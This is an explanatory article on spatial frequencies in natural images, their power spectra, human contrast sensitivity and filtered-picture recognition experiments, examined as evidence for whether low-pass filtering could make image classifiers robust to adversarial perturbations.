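# Spatial frequencies in natural images, human object recognition and adversarial robustness

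## Spatial frequency and the argument for filtering images

Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern goes from light to dark and back within a given distance. Broad, soft variation, such as the shading of a sky, has a low spatial frequency, and narrow variation, such as the hairs of a dog's coat, has a high one. Almost any photograph contains both. Vision scientists have worked with the idea since the 1960s, when Fergus Campbell and John Robson used striped patterns to measure what people can see. Machine-learning researchers took it up later because of a flaw in neural networks that label photographs. These networks were often about as accurate as people, but they made gross errors when someone altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. People seemed to recognise things from the coarse content of a picture, and the alterations looked like fine noise, so an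 obvious remedy to try was blurring the picture or teaching the network to ignore fine detail.

### Pictures as sums of gratings

The basic pattern is a grating, a set of parallel stripes whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. Four properties define a grating. Frequency is how close together the stripes are, orientation is which way they run, and amplitude is how far the brightness rises above and falls below its mean. Phase is the position of the stripes, so shifting a grating by half a cycle swaps its light and dark stripes.

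The two-dimensional Fourier transform finds the gratings that add up to a given picture. For a grey picture of N by N pixels (N even) the sum is

I(x, y) = Σ A(u, v) · cos( 2π(ux + vy)/N + φ(u, v) )

where I is the brightness at column x and row y, and u and v run over the whole numbers from −N/2 to N/2 − 1. The grating with label (u, v) completes u cycles across the picture and v cycles down it. Its frequency is therefore √(u² + v²) cycles per image, and the ratio of v to u gives its orientation. A is its amplitude and φ its phase. The term with u = v = 0 has no stripes at all and carries the picture's mean brightness.

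The Fourier transform loses no information, because adding the gratings back together restores every pixel. A picture 224 pixels square, a common input size for image-recognition networks, has 50,176 pixels. Since (u, v) and (−u, −v) describe the same grating, the transform produces about 25,000 gratings, each with an amplitude and a phase, or about 50,000 numbers in total. Each amplitude and phase depends on the whole picture, whereas a pixel belongs to one spot, which is why *Visual crowding illustrates the inadequacy of local vs. global* treats Fourier analysis as a global model of vision.

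Squaring the amplitudes gives the power spectrum, the distribution of a picture's squared contrast over frequencies. The power spectrum leaves out the phases, which determine where the gratings line up. An edge appears where gratings of many frequencies line up, so two pictures can have the same power spectrum and look nothing alike. Because an edge contains both low and high frequencies, removing the high ones softens it but does not eliminate it.

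*Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images* (Perfetto, Wilder and Walther, 2020) uses a typical filtering procedure. The procedure takes the Fourier transform of the picture, multiplies each amplitude by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the grating's frequency, leaves the phases unchanged, and transforms the result back into a picture. The set of multipliers is called the mask. A low-pass filter has a mask near 1 below some cutoff frequency and near 0 above it, and it blurs the picture. Subtracting that mask from 1 gives a high-pass filter, which leaves thin light and dark lines on grey. A band-pass filter applies a high-pass filter and then a low-pass filter with a higher cutoff, which keeps only the frequencies between the two cutoffs.

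How abruptly the mask falls off makes a visible difference. The simplest mask consists only of ones and zeros. Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, used one of these: they kept the coefficients inside a central square of the frequency plane and deleted the others. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a square 12 coefficients across keeps 144 out of 1,024. So sharp a cut tends to leave ripples beside the edges in the picture, an artefact with the name of ringing. A Gaussian mask, which does the same thing as the "Gaussian blur" in photo software, avoids the ripples but never quite reaches zero, so some of the unwanted band survives. Perfetto and colleagues recommend a compromise from electrical engineering, the Butterworth filter, whose low-pass multiplier at frequency f is

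H(f) = 1 / (1 + (f/c)^(2n))

with c the cutoff and n the order, for which they suggest 2. At that order the filter passes 94 per cent of the amplitude at half the cutoff, 50 per cent at the cutoff and 6 per cent at twice the cutoff. "Everything below 1 cycle per degree" is thus a slightly loose description of what people in such an experiment look at.

### Units, octaves and the word "low"

Spatial frequency is the number of cycles over a given distance, and the literature uses three distances: the width of the picture, the width of the object, and a degree of visual angle, which measures how much of the field of view something takes up. If a picture spans 8 degrees and a grating completes 28 cycles across it, the grating's frequency is 28 cycles per image, or 28/8 = 3.5 cycles per degree. If the viewer steps back to twice the distance, the picture spans about 4 degrees and the grating has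 about 7 cycles per degree, although the image file is unchanged. If a dog fills half the picture's width, only 14 of the 28 cycles cross it, so the frequency is 14 cycles per object. Cropping the picture tightly around the dog makes the frequency 14 cycles per image as well.

Whether a frequency counts as "low" therefore depends on the unit, and may also depend on the viewing distance or the size of the object. A network has no viewing distance, so its natural units are cycles per image or cycles per pixel. Using a result about people to predict how a network will behave always requires converting between units.

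Researchers usually compare frequencies by ratio and call a doubling an octave, so the steps from 3.5 to 7 and from 28 to 56 cycles per image are each one octave. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, divided the range of a 224-pixel picture into seven octave-wide bands centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Vertical or horizontal stripes can't exceed 112 cycles per image in such a picture, because a cycle needs at least two pixels. Higher octaves contain many more gratings than lower ones. Three quarters of the picture's Fourier coefficients lie outside the central square that extends to 56 cycles per image in each direction, so noise spread evenly over the coefficients is mostly high-frequency.

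Caplette, West and colleagues (2014), in *Affective and contextual values modulate spatial frequency use in object recognition*, compared earlier experiments on people and found no consensus on which spatial frequencies count as "low" or "high". The top of the "low" range was 5 cycles per object in one study and 15 in another, while the bottom of the "high" range varied from 20 to 65. The disagreement was larger in cycles per degree. The "low" range ended below 0.4 in one experiment and above 2.4 in another, and the "high" range began at 1.4 in one and 6.5 in another, so a grating of 2 cycles per degree could have counted as low in one experiment and high in another.

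The same cutoff in cycles per degree allows more cycles per image when the picture spans more of the visual field. Perfetto and colleagues set their low cutoff at only 1 cycle per degree, but their pictures filled a screen about 39 degrees across, so the cutoff was 39 cycles per image. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained networks to favour particular frequency bands. They note that the literature does not establish which low range should matter for robustness, and they tried several. One "low" condition preserved only frequencies below 3.5 cycles per image. Another took its range from a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5. If that means 1.5 pixels in a 224-pixel picture, the blur halves the amplitude at about 28 cycles per image, three octaves above the 3.5-cycle cutoff.

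### The contrast sensitivity function

People see some spatial frequencies better than others. The contrast of a grating is the difference between its brightest and darkest luminance divided by their sum. A person's threshold is the smallest contrast at which they can reliably detect the grating or tell which way its stripes run. Contrast sensitivity is one divided by the threshold, so someone who needs a contrast of 1 per cent has a sensitivity of 100. Plotting sensitivity against spatial frequency gives the contrast sensitivity function, which is shaped roughly like an upside-down U.

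Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart*, measured contrast sensitivity by showing people gratings at seven frequencies from 0.5 to 30 cycles per degree, with 48 trials at each frequency, and asking whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. A computer adjusted the contrast from trial to trial to find the level at which a person answered correctly 82 per cent of the time.

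The peak usually falls somewhere between 2 and 5 cycles per degree. *Edges and gradients in lightness illusions* puts the peak of Campbell and Robson's curve at 3, with a gentler fall below it than above. *The Pattern of Retinal Ganglion Cell Loss* tested fifteen people with normal sight for comparison with patients. Their sensitivity peaked on average at about 2.2 cycles per degree, where they could detect a contrast of around 0.6 per cent. Some of the spread presumably comes from differences in apparatus and procedure.

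The curve ends at the high frequency where even full-contrast stripes merge into grey. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) measured this limit for modern displays in *Resolution limit of the eye* by moving a screen on rails towards and away from 18 observers. The average limit was 94 pixels per degree, and some individuals reached 120. At two pixels per cycle, these are 47 and 60 cycles per degree. On an eye chart, 20/20 vision corresponds to only 30 cycles per degree, and young people with healthy eyes can generally see finer detail than that.

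In the picture that spans 8 degrees, the finest upright stripes that 224 pixels can hold have 14 cycles per degree, well within these limits. People can therefore see detail this fine, so when they overlook a small change to such a picture, its low contrast must be much of the reason. The function describes only how well people detect a lone grating on a blank field, not which frequencies they use to tell a cat from a dog.

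### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone has computed in order to make a model give a wrong answer. Let x be a picture, y its correct label and f a classifier with parameters θ. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. During training, an algorithm adjusts θ to make the loss small. The attacker holds θ fixed and changes the picture to make the loss large:

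δ = arg max L( f(x + δ; θ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, with one number per pixel and colour channel, ε is the perturbation budget, and the bars denote a measure of the perturbation's size. This measure is usually the largest change to any single value, which lets the attacker alter every pixel at once as long as no value changes by more than ε. The main alternative is the square root of the summed squared changes, which lets the attacker make large changes to a few pixels if the changes to the rest are small.

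Attackers rarely solve this maximisation exactly. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent, computes which way each pixel value should move to raise the loss, takes a small step that way, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Its basic form requires access to the model's parameters. Typical budgets are tiny. Shao and colleagues describe changes of up to 3 levels on the 255-level brightness scale as practically invisible, and Bernhard and colleagues allowed changes of up to 3 per cent of the range, or nearly 8 levels. A change of 30 levels is clearly visible as a noisy texture, but people still name the object correctly.

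Adversarial training turns the attack into a lesson. At each step of training, the algorithm computes a perturbation against the current model, adds it to the picture, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered picture with its correct label:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Adversarial training is slow because it computes an attack at every step, and the resulting model usually does somewhat worse on unaltered pictures. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-Frequency Discriminability for Revealing Adversarial Perturbations*, add that the protection may not extend to kinds of attack absent from the training. If it worked, a filter in front of an existing model would require far less computation.

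### The argument in four steps

The case for filtering runs as follows.

1. Natural images hold most of their contrast at low spatial frequencies.
2. People recognise objects mainly from those low frequencies.
3. Adversarial perturbations have a different distribution over frequencies, with more of their power at the high end.
4. So removing high frequencies, or training a model to discount them, should protect it.

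Each step is an empirical claim, including the last one, for all that it begins with "so".

The argument is appealing because the Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so a filter h of the kind described above acts on the picture and the perturbation separately: h(x + δ) = h(x) + h(δ). If most of x lies at low frequencies and most of δ at high ones, a low-pass filter removes much of the perturbation and little of the picture. The amplitude of natural images does fall roughly in inverse proportion to frequency. But a small share of the contrast could still carry much of the information that distinguishes one breed of dog from another, so the filter's effect on the picture has to be measured by the loss of recognition as well as the loss of contrast.

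One argument for filtering images comes from human vision, which these perturbations mostly fail to fool. Bernhard and colleagues start from the view that people classify images mainly by their low frequencies, and call it "a natural hypothesis" that a model that did the same would be more robust. Shao and colleagues give the usual rationale, that coarse structure stays stable when an object turns or the light changes, while fine texture does not. They also describe a rival account, based on Subramanian and colleagues' finding that people depend on a one-octave band in the middle of the range, starting at about 28 cycles per image. On that account, a filter that removes frequencies above 14 cycles per image would discard the band people use.

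Wang and colleagues call the claim about perturbations a conjecture and say that researchers generally accept it "despite the lack of serious proofs". They believe it because the power of natural images follows a regular law, whereas the attacker's formula contains no term for frequency, so nothing in it makes the perturbation follow that law. This is a reason to expect a difference, but a weaker reason to expect the surplus at high frequencies in particular, because the same formula would let the attacker put the whole budget into low frequencies if the model were most sensitive there.

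An attacker who knows that a filter h is applied before the model can maximise L( f(h(x + δ); θ), y ) instead. Because h consists only of multiplications and additions, projected gradient descent works through it easily. The defence then depends on how much damage a perturbation can do within the frequency band that the filter passes, and on how well the model still recognises ordinary images from that band alone.

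## Measurements of natural images

About forty years of measurements support the claim that natural images hold most of their contrast at low frequencies, and it is the best supported of the four steps. In most collections of photographs, the amplitude of the gratings falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the spatial frequency. Power is the square of amplitude, so it falls roughly as 1/f². On logarithmic axes, these relationships are straight lines with slopes of about −1 for amplitude and −2 for power. Researchers report either slope, often without the minus sign, so an amplitude slope of −1.2 and a power exponent of 2.4 are the same result.

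### From six photographs to thousands

Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, photographed six scenes in England and Greece, avoiding buildings, roads and other artificial objects. He scanned the black-and-white negatives at 256 by 256 pixels and averaged the amplitude at each frequency over all orientations. Camera blur makes the spectrum fall faster, so he photographed a point of light with the same camera and film and used the result to correct the spectra. All six had an amplitude slope of roughly −1. Field made no effort to ensure that the scenes were typical, and he named some exceptions, such as a field of grass and the night sky.

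For *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek photographed a wood in New Jersey in spring. They placed the camera at random points along a path, turned it until no nearby object was in the frame, and kept it almost level to exclude most of the sky and ground. They took 45 pictures spanning 15 degrees of visual angle and 25 zoomed-in pictures spanning 3 degrees. Together, the two sets covered about 2.5 decades of spatial frequency (a factor of about 300), and the power fell along a single line with a slope of −1.81.

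They also tested more directly whether the woodland images have the same statistics at every scale. They averaged the logarithm of brightness over square blocks, from 1 to 32 pixels wide, and plotted how often each value occurred. After they rescaled the plots to the same overall contrast, the curves for all six block sizes lay on top of one another. None was a bell curve. Averages of about a thousand independent pixels would have formed one, so pixels far apart in these images must still be correlated.

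Tolhurst, Tadmor and Chao analysed a broader sample of 135 photographs in 1992 and found amplitude slopes between −0.8 and −1.5, with a mean of −1.2. About a quarter of the spectra were visibly curved, so a single slope describes those photographs only roughly. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) gives the same range and typical value for natural scenes. Power is the square of amplitude, so a power spectrum of 1/f^2.4 may describe an average photograph better than the usual 1/f².

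Later measurements have mostly agreed. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (Koroteev and Aistov, 2022) reports a power slope close to −2, over more than a factor of ten in frequency, for 12,000 patches from a collection of about 4,000 nature photographs. *Photoreceptor-specific scene statistics reveal melanopic structure in natural environments* (Tabandeh and Spitschan, 2026) reports 671 measurements of 118 views in five cities, indoors and outdoors. Its slopes are for melanopsin, a light-sensitive pigment in the eye that helps set the body clock, but the melanopsin images correlate closely with those for the cones, the receptors used in daylight vision. Amplitude slopes clustered around −1.1 outdoors and −1.4 in rooms without windows. The shallowest (−0.20) and steepest (−1.74) slopes both came from outdoor scenes, so the law describes averages much better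 than individual images.

The pictures used to train neural networks also follow a power law, but reported exponents range from about 2.1 to about 3. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) reports 2.46 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Everything at Every Scale* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2.1 for two reduced-size versions of ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels wide. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (Randono, 2025) reports about 3 for STL-10, a set of 96-pixel pictures. The methods differ enough to account for some of the spread. Kihara and colleagues discarded both ends of the frequency range and fitted a straight line to the rest, whereas Chen and colleagues used a different transform and fitted a curve that levels off at the lowest frequencies.

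The border of a picture affects the result because the Fourier transform treats the picture as one tile in a repeating pattern. The left edge rarely matches the right, or the top the bottom, so there are sharp jumps at the seams, which add power to vertical and horizontal gratings. Randono left those gratings out of the fit. Other people fade the picture out towards its border, but this changes the picture.

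The slope of the power spectrum also depends on subject matter. *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art* found that cartoons, comics and manga have much the same slope as natural scenes, while photographs of faces and household objects have significantly different slopes. Object-recognition datasets contain many close-ups, so measurements of landscapes are an imperfect guide to their spectra.

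### Equal energy in every octave

In a power spectrum of exactly 1/f², every octave of spatial frequency contains the same total power. A grating of 56 cycles per image has on average 1/64 of the power of a grating of 7 cycles, but the octave around 56 cycles contains about 64 times as many gratings as the octave around 7.

Let g(f) be the average power of a single grating at frequency f. In the plane of all gratings, those with frequencies near f form a ring of circumference 2πf, so the ring contributes energy in proportion to 2πf · g(f). ("Energy" here means power added up over a band of frequencies.) The energy between f and some multiple nf is

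E(f, nf) = ∫ g(u) · 2πu du, from u = f to u = nf

If g(u) = k/u², with k a constant, the integrand is 2πk/u, and

E(f, nf) = 2πk · ln n

The result does not depend on the starting frequency f. Setting n = 2 gives 2πk · ln 2 for every octave, whether it runs from 1 to 2 cycles per image or from 56 to 112. Field added up the energy in each octave of his six pictures and found a good deal of variation between pictures, but no octave consistently had more than the rest.

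The derivation also runs backwards, as Field showed, and that gives a reason to expect 1/f² in the first place. Suppose a viewer steps back to a times the original distance. Everything in the scene shrinks on the eye, and energy that lay between f and nf now lies between af and anf. If scenes have the same statistics from every distance, the energy between f and nf has to be the same for every f. Differentiating E(f, nf) with respect to f and setting the result to zero gives

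n · g(nf) · 2πnf = g(f) · 2πf, so g(nf) = g(f)/n²

which holds for every n only if g is proportional to 1/f².

Ruderman and Bialek argue that scenes look statistically alike from every distance because a scene contains objects at all distances, so no particular angular size stands out. They add that this is a property of a large collection of scenes, and that a single picture need not look the same when enlarged. Exponents other than 2 are compatible with a looser kind of scale invariance. Chen and colleagues point out that only power laws keep their shape under rescaling, apart from a constant factor. With an exponent of 1.81 or 2.4, zooming in changes the overall contrast but not the form of the spectrum.

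### The balance in a 224-pixel picture

A picture 224 pixels wide can hold vertical stripes of 1 to 112 cycles per image, which is ln 112/ln 2, or about 6.8 octaves. With a 1/f² spectrum, the share of the energy below 28 cycles per image is

ln 28 / ln 112 = 3.33 / 4.72 ≈ 71 per cent

and the two octaves above 28 cycles share the other 29 per cent. (This leaves out the picture's mean brightness, and also the diagonal gratings finer than 112 cycles.) White noise has the same average power in every grating, so its energy depends only on how many gratings there are, and the share below 28 cycles is (28² − 1)/(112² − 1), or about 6 per cent. A low-pass filter that cut off sharply at 28 cycles would therefore remove 94 per cent of the energy of white noise and 29 per cent of the energy of the picture. Adversarial perturbations aren't white noise, though, and their spectra need measurements of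 their own.

For a power exponent p other than 2, the share below 28 cycles is (28^(2−p) − 1)/(112^(2−p) − 1). This share is very sensitive to p.

| Power exponent | Example | Energy below 28 cycles | Energy from 28 to 56 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White noise | 6% | 19% |
| 1.6 | Shallowest of the 135 photographs of 1992 | 50% | 22% |
| 1.81 | Ruderman and Bialek's wood | 61% | 18% |
| 2 | Field's approximate law | 71% | 15% |
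| 2.4 | Mean of the 135 photographs | 87% | 8% |
| 3 | Steepest of the 135 photographs; Randono's STL-10 pictures | 97% | 2% |

Across ordinary photographs, "most of the contrast is at low frequencies" can mean anything from half to nearly all of it. The share also depends on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 28 to 14 cycles per image reduces the low-frequency share of a 1/f² picture's energy from 71 to 56 per cent. Shares of energy also exaggerate the imbalance, because energy is squared contrast. Frequencies above 28 cycles per image have 29 per cent of a 1/f² picture's energy, but their root-mean-square contrast, the usual measure of a pattern's strength, is √0.29, or 54 per cent, of the whole picture's.

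The last column shows the octave that Subramanian and colleagues found people depend on. That octave contains about a seventh of the energy if the exponent is 2, and about a fiftieth if it is 3.

### Edges, occlusion and the sizes of objects

The oldest explanation for scale invariance in natural images is that they contain sharp edges, but isolated sharp edges should produce a power spectrum of about 1/f³, which is steeper than most measurements of natural scenes. Brightness along a line that crosses a sharp edge is a step, and the power of a step falls as 1/f². This appears to match the measured spectra, but it applies only to a one-dimensional slice of the image. In the two-dimensional plane of gratings, a long straight edge puts its energy into gratings of one orientation only. Averaging over all orientations spreads that energy around a ring whose circumference grows with f, which adds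 another factor of 1/f.

Another candidate is occlusion, the fact that near objects hide parts of the objects behind them. Daniel Ruderman proposed in 1997 that the distribution of object sizes was responsible instead, and he supported this with the dead leaves model, which treats a picture as a view of ground covered in fallen leaves. Zylberberg, Pfau and DeWeese (2012), in *Dead leaves and the dirty ground*, extended the model to leaves that light can pass through. It works like this:

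1. Choose the diameter s of a disc at random, with probability proportional to 1/s^γ, so that small discs are common and large ones rare.
2. Choose its brightness b at random, from values that average zero (zero standing for mid-grey).
3. Drop it at a random place. Each pixel under it changes from its old brightness I to (1 − a)b + aI, where a is the transparency. An opaque disc has a = 0 and simply replaces what was there.
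4. Repeat until further discs no longer change the statistics of the picture.

In their simulations, Zylberberg and colleagues placed a million discs on each 256-by-256-pixel image, enough to cover it about a hundred times.

The mathematics depends on a neat trick. Let C(q) be the average product of the brightnesses of two pixels a distance q apart, which measures how alike such pixels are. The power spectrum is the Fourier transform of C. Dropping one more disc on a finished picture gives another picture of the same kind, so on average it can't change C. The new disc covers both pixels with probability P₂, exactly one of them with probability P₁, and otherwise neither. Take opaque discs first. If the disc misses both pixels, their average product stays at C. If it covers one, the product averages zero, because the new brightness is independent of the old and averages zero. If it covers both,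 they have the same brightness and the product averages ⟨b²⟩, the mean square brightness of a disc. Hence

C = (1 − P₁ − P₂) · C + P₂ · ⟨b²⟩, so C = ⟨b²⟩ · P₂ / (P₁ + P₂)

If every disc has the same transparency a, the same reasoning gives

C = ⟨b²⟩ · (1 − a) · P₂ / (P₁ + (1 + a) · P₂)

For pixels much further apart than the width of the smallest disc, P₂ is much smaller than P₁, and P₁ hardly changes with distance. The formula then reduces to a constant times (1 − a)P₂, so transparency weakens the correlation by the same factor at every distance without changing its form.

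The form comes from P₂, which depends on the disc sizes. Only a disc wider than q can cover both pixels, and a disc's chance of covering a given point is proportional to its area, and so to s². The sum of s² · 1/s^γ over all diameters above q is proportional to 1/q^(γ−3), for γ greater than 3. The corresponding power spectrum is proportional to 1/f^(5−γ). With γ = 3.2 the exponent is 1.8, almost exactly the value Ruderman and Bialek measured in the wood.

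When Zylberberg and colleagues gave all the discs the same diameter, the power law disappeared. Pixels more than one diameter apart were uncorrelated, the spectrum had ripples, and transparency now changed its form. Koroteev and Aistov found something similar with overlapping squares. Squares of mixed sizes gave a slope that followed the same 5 − γ rule over much of the range they tried, while squares of a single size gave a rippling spectrum that fell at roughly 1/f³, as expected from edges alone.

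A picture of equal-sized opaque discs has sharp edges and occlusion, but its spectrum does not follow a power law. A picture of partly transparent discs with the right mixture of sizes does have a power-law spectrum, even though the discs only partly occlude each other. In this model, then, the power law must come from the mixture of sizes. Zylberberg and colleagues think this also explains why mammograms, which are X-ray images of partly transparent tissue, have power-law spectra.

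Real photographs provide some support for this. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) reports that Ruderman converted every greyscale image in a set to pure black and white. This removed all the shading, but the power exponent changed only from 1.81 to 1.80, so the layout of light and dark regions was evidently enough to produce it.

Still, finding a distribution of sizes that would produce the observed spectrum is not the same as measuring the sizes of real objects. In 2001, Balboa, Tyler and Grzywacz simulated opaque objects whose sizes did not follow a power law and still got nearly straight spectra. A nearly straight line over a limited range of frequencies is weak evidence for any one mechanism. The size explanation does make sense of the variation between pictures, since a lawn, which consists of many small things, should have a shallower spectrum than a close-up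 of a mug, which has a few large smooth areas.

### Energy and information

Images can have a lot of contrast at frequencies that are of little use to a viewer, so these measurements don't show which frequencies are useful. For example, a gradual darkening from one side of a photograph to the other has a lot of energy at the lowest frequencies, but it doesn't help a viewer decide whether the animal in the middle is a cat.

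Randono made noise with the same spectrum as a set of photographs by dividing the amplitude of each grating in white noise by f^1.5 and transforming the result back into a picture. The picture has the same balance of coarse and fine contrast as the photographs and looks like clouds, but it contains nothing recognisable because the phases are random.

Vision scientists have made the same point since the early 1980s by swapping the phases of two photographs. They take the Fourier transforms of, say, a face and a street, combine the amplitudes of the face with the phases of the street, and transform back. The result looks like a murky street. Even setting every amplitude to the same value while keeping the original phases usually preserves the outlines of the scene.

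Part of the reason is that natural images have similar amplitudes. Amplitudes therefore can't do much to tell photographs apart, and swapping them changes little. The same problem limits what can be concluded from a mammogram experiment in *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images*. Looking at one kind of image for a while changes how the next one appears, and when researchers swapped amplitudes and phases between images of fatty and dense breast tissue, this after-effect followed the phases. But the two kinds of tissue have similar amplitude spectra, so swapping amplitudes could have had little effect. Amplitudes still carry some information. A windowless room tends to have a steeper amplitude spectrum than an outdoor view, and weakening the high frequencies makes any picture look blurred.

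The demonstrations also leave open which frequencies matter, because a swap exchanges the phases at every frequency at once. Outlines contain low frequencies as well as high ones. Kihara and colleagues used an edge detector to reduce a picture from ImageNet to a line drawing, then split the drawing into frequency bands. Most of the drawing's energy lay in the lowest 30 per cent of the range, which in a 224-pixel picture means below about 34 cycles per image, and almost none lay in the top 40 per cent. However, this result comes from only one picture and is again a measurement of energy.

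Two bands of spatial frequencies with equal energy can convey different amounts of information, and information theory gives a rough idea of the difference. If a grating has average power S and the receiver adds noise of power N, the grating can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. Suppose that S/N is 100 at 56 cycles per image in a picture whose power falls as 1/f². S/N is then 6,400 at 7 cycles. The coarser grating has 64 times the power, but it can convey only 6.3 bits, compared with 3.3 for the finer one, because information grows with the logarithm of power. An octave around 56 cycles also contains 64 times as many gratings as an octave around 7, so it can convey about 34 times as much information in total with the same energy.

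The calculation measures information about the picture, including the position of every twig, and most of that information is irrelevant to naming the object. So the calculation doesn't show that people recognise objects from high frequencies, either.

### Efficient coding

The visual system does not seem to treat a frequency as important merely because it has a lot of energy. Horace Barlow suggested in 1961 that the early stages of vision serve to remove redundancy, meaning signals that repeat what others have already conveyed. A 1/f² picture is highly redundant because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. Ruderman and Bialek calculated that an array of light receptors exposed to their woodland scenes would convey less than 2 bits per receptor per picture with a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise, although a receptor with that little noise could convey about 5 bits.

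A filter that amplifies high frequencies can remove the correlation between neighbouring signals. If the amplitude of the input falls as 1/f and the filter's gain rises in proportion to f, the output has the same amplitude at every frequency, and neighbouring signals are no longer correlated. At the highest frequencies, however, the signal is so weak that the filter would mostly amplify noise, so the best filter's gain rises with frequency, peaks and then falls, much as the contrast sensitivity function does. Zylberberg and colleagues cite work suggesting that the first stages of mammalian vision filter the signal in roughly this way. *Visual adaptation and the amplitude spectra of radiological images* describes efficient coding as a good predictor of how cells in the retina and early visual cortex respond to different frequencies.

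Field applied the idea to the visual cortex, where many cells respond to a limited band of frequencies in one small part of the view. If each cell's band is a fixed number of octaves wide, a 1/f² picture gives cells tuned to coarse and fine patterns about equally strong signals. He varied the width of the bands in a model and measured how much of each picture's energy the most active few per cent of the model cells captured. For nearly all of his six pictures, they captured the most when the bands were between half an octave and one and a half octaves wide, which is close to the widths that physiologists find in real cells.

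Later stages of vision thus receive a signal that has already lost much of the imbalance between low and high frequencies. If people do rely on low frequencies to recognise objects, the reason can't simply be that those frequencies dominate the photograph. Every measurement of natural images so far is consistent with people using the frequencies below 28 cycles per image or using only the octave above them. Deciding between these possibilities requires experiments in which people try to recognise pictures with some frequencies missing or masked by noise.

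## Experiments that remove frequencies from pictures

People can recognise letters, faces, objects and scenes from low spatial frequencies alone. They can also recognise many of the same things from high frequencies alone. The second step of the argument for filtering requires that people normally rely on low frequencies, and experiments that remove frequencies therefore don't establish it.

In the basic design, the experimenter applies a low-pass filter to a set of pictures, shows them one at a time and asks viewers to identify each one. Lowering the cutoff makes the pictures blurrier and the answers less accurate. The experimenter plots accuracy against cutoff and finds the cutoff at which accuracy falls to a chosen level, often 80 per cent. Parish and Sperling (1991) trace the approach to Ginsburg, who in the late 1970s looked at filtered letters himself and noted that they seemed clearly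 recognisable once the cutoff reached 1 to 2 cycles per letter width.

If people still name the pictures correctly when everything above the cutoff is missing, the frequencies below it are sufficient for the task. But the higher frequencies may also be sufficient, and people may use those instead when they see the whole picture. A drop in accuracy is a little more informative, since it means the missing frequencies contained something the remaining ones couldn't replace.

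### Letters and faces

In *Spatial-frequency cutoff requirements for pattern recognition in central and peripheral vision*, Kwon and Legge (2011) measured cutoffs for the 26 letters and for the faces of 26 celebrities. Participants saw a blurred letter or face for 150 milliseconds, then picked it out from all 26 possibilities. The letters to choose from were in another font and the opposite case, so that nobody could succeed just by matching shapes. Kwon and Legge kept the filter's cutoff at 1.5 cycles per degree and varied the size of the picture, so a letter one degree high had a cutoff of 1.5 cycles per letter, and a letter 0.6 degrees high had a cutoff of 0.9. They used six sizes, with 100 trials at each. Their cutoffs for 80 per cent accuracy were as follows.

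| Pictures | Looking straight at them | 10 degrees below the point of gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase letters | 0.90 cycles per letter | 1.06 |
| Uppercase letters | 1.14 cycles per letter | 1.36 |
| Faces with hair | 2.59 cycles per face width | 3.31 |
| Faces without hair | 4.23 cycles per face width | 7.32 |

These are very low frequencies. If a face with hair filled the width of a picture, 2.59 cycles per face would be more than three octaves below the band that Subramanian and colleagues found people depend on, which starts at 28 cycles per image. But the task was easier than recognising a stranger's photograph in a newspaper, because the participants knew the celebrities, had looked through all 26 faces beforehand and only had to choose among them.

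The cutoffs differ between rows because things that look more alike need a higher cutoff. Uppercase letters have no tails or tall stems to set them apart, and faces are harder to distinguish without their hairlines. The frequency above which detail stops mattering therefore depends on the particular set of letters or faces being told apart.

The figure of 0.9 cycles per letter seems surprisingly low. A pattern with no frequencies above that needs only about 1.8 samples across the letter and 1.8 down to describe it completely, or fewer than four in all. If each of four samples could only be black or white, there would be 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns, too few for 26 letters. Part of the explanation may be that the filter, a third-order Butterworth, was gradual. It passes a fifth of the amplitude at 1.25 times the cutoff and 8 per cent at 1.5 times. Kwon and Legge also measured letter size by the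 height of a lowercase x, so a tall letter such as b spans more than 0.9 cycles from top to bottom.

*Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters* (Kwon and Legge, 2013) examines the explanation that people use shades of grey to recognize blurred letters. Seven people performed two tasks: saying which of two brief intervals contained a letter, and saying which letter it was. A computer adjusted the contrast to find the lowest level at which each person was right about 79 per cent of the time. With sharp lowercase letters, recognition required 1.41 times as much contrast as detection. With letters blurred to a cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter, it required 8.93 times as much. The extra requirement disappeared once the cutoff rose above roughly 1.5 cycles per letter.

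Heavily blurred letters look much alike, and the small differences between them are visible only when the letters have high contrast. Kwon and Legge compared people with an ideal observer, a program that makes the best possible decision from a noisy image. Like people, the ideal observer needed much more contrast to recognise the blurriest letters than to detect them (6.77 times as much), so most of the difficulty comes from the letters rather than from human vision. A low-frequency band that is enough for recognition in a sharp black-on-white display may therefore not be enough in fog, which reduces contrast.

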